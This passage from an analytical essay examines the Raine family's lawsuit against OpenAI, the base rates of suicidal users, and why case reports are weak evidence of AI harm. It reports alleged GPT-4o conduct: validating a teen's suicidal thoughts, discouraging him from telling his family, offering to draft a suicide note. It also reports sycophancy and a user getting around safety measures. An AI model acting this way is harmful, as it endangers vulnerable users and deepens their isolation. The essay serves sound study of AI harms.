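In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who died by suicide that April. They allege that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it about his distress. They allege that the chatbot, running on GPT-4o, validated his suicidal thoughts, supplied harmful information, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to help him write a suicide note. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm but that nobody intervened.

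OpenAI denies responsibility. In its court response that November, it said ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times over about nine months. It said he had broken the terms of use by getting around its safety measures, and had thought about suicide for years before using the chatbot. OpenAI also said the complaint quoted selectively from the conversations. The family's lawyer rejected this response as an attempt to blame their son.

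Both accounts come from parties to a lawsuit, and neither is a court finding. Both say that he talked to ChatGPT for months and that suicide came up many times. They disagree mainly about how to characterize the conversations as a whole and whether they contributed to his death. Unlike the doctors in Seattle, the court can examine the messages, so it should at least be able to establish what the model wrote.

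The cause of a suicide is rarely a single event, and a transcript can't show what would have happened without the conversation. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users at the time, that is

800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people

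Many people in distress talk to chatbots, so some would die afterward even if chatbots had no effect on anyone, or helped more people than they harmed. A death after a conversation is therefore weak evidence by itself that the chatbot caused harm. What the chatbot wrote and how the person responded over time are much stronger evidence.

If the family's allegations are true, a text-only restriction would have helped little here, as with the flattering GPT-4o update. In their complaint, the family also blames the design of GPT-4o, which they say encouraged emotional dependence. OpenAI faced seven more lawsuits about harm from ChatGPT that November, including four over suicides.

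### Rates, comparisons and aims

The number of known cases depends mostly on how easy the harm is to detect. Charlotin could find hundreds of filings with invented citations because courts publish their decisions and opposing lawyers have a reason to check. There is only one well-known case of bromide poisoning after a chatbot consultation, but a patient who followed milder bad advice would probably recover at home or see a doctor who never asked about chatbots. The counts are therefore poor evidence of how much harm legal text does compared with medical text.

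Rates can't be calculated even for the better-documented cases. The rate of invented citations depends on the number of filings prepared with AI, which nobody records, and Charlotin's total includes only invented citations that a court noticed and wrote about. The VA list has a known total, but nobody outside the department knows how many of its recommendations led to a cancellation, or how many of the cancelled contracts the VA needed.

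Case reports also don't show what people would have done without AI. Before ChatGPT, lawyers misquoted decisions (though they seldom invented whole ones), consultants produced weak reports, and officials cancelled useful contracts. The man in Seattle might have found sodium bromide through a search engine. And nobody publishes a case report when a chatbot talks somebody out of a dangerous diet, so a collection of cases would look alarming even if AI advice were safer than the alternatives. Comparing AI advice with the alternatives requires groups of similar people who did and didn't use AI, as in the trials.

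None of these cases proves that a model had an unwanted aim. The invented citations look like errors, since they appear in the work of plaintiffs, defendants and judges' staff, and tend to embarrass the people who asked for them. The contract values also look like errors. The allegations about GPT-4o could involve an unwanted aim, because sycophancy counts as one and OpenAI admitted that a later update had made the same model too sycophantic. But one user's transcript isn't enough to distinguish a sycophantic tendency from a series of bad answers. That would take a controlled test, like CrowdStrike's comparison of code written for different customers.
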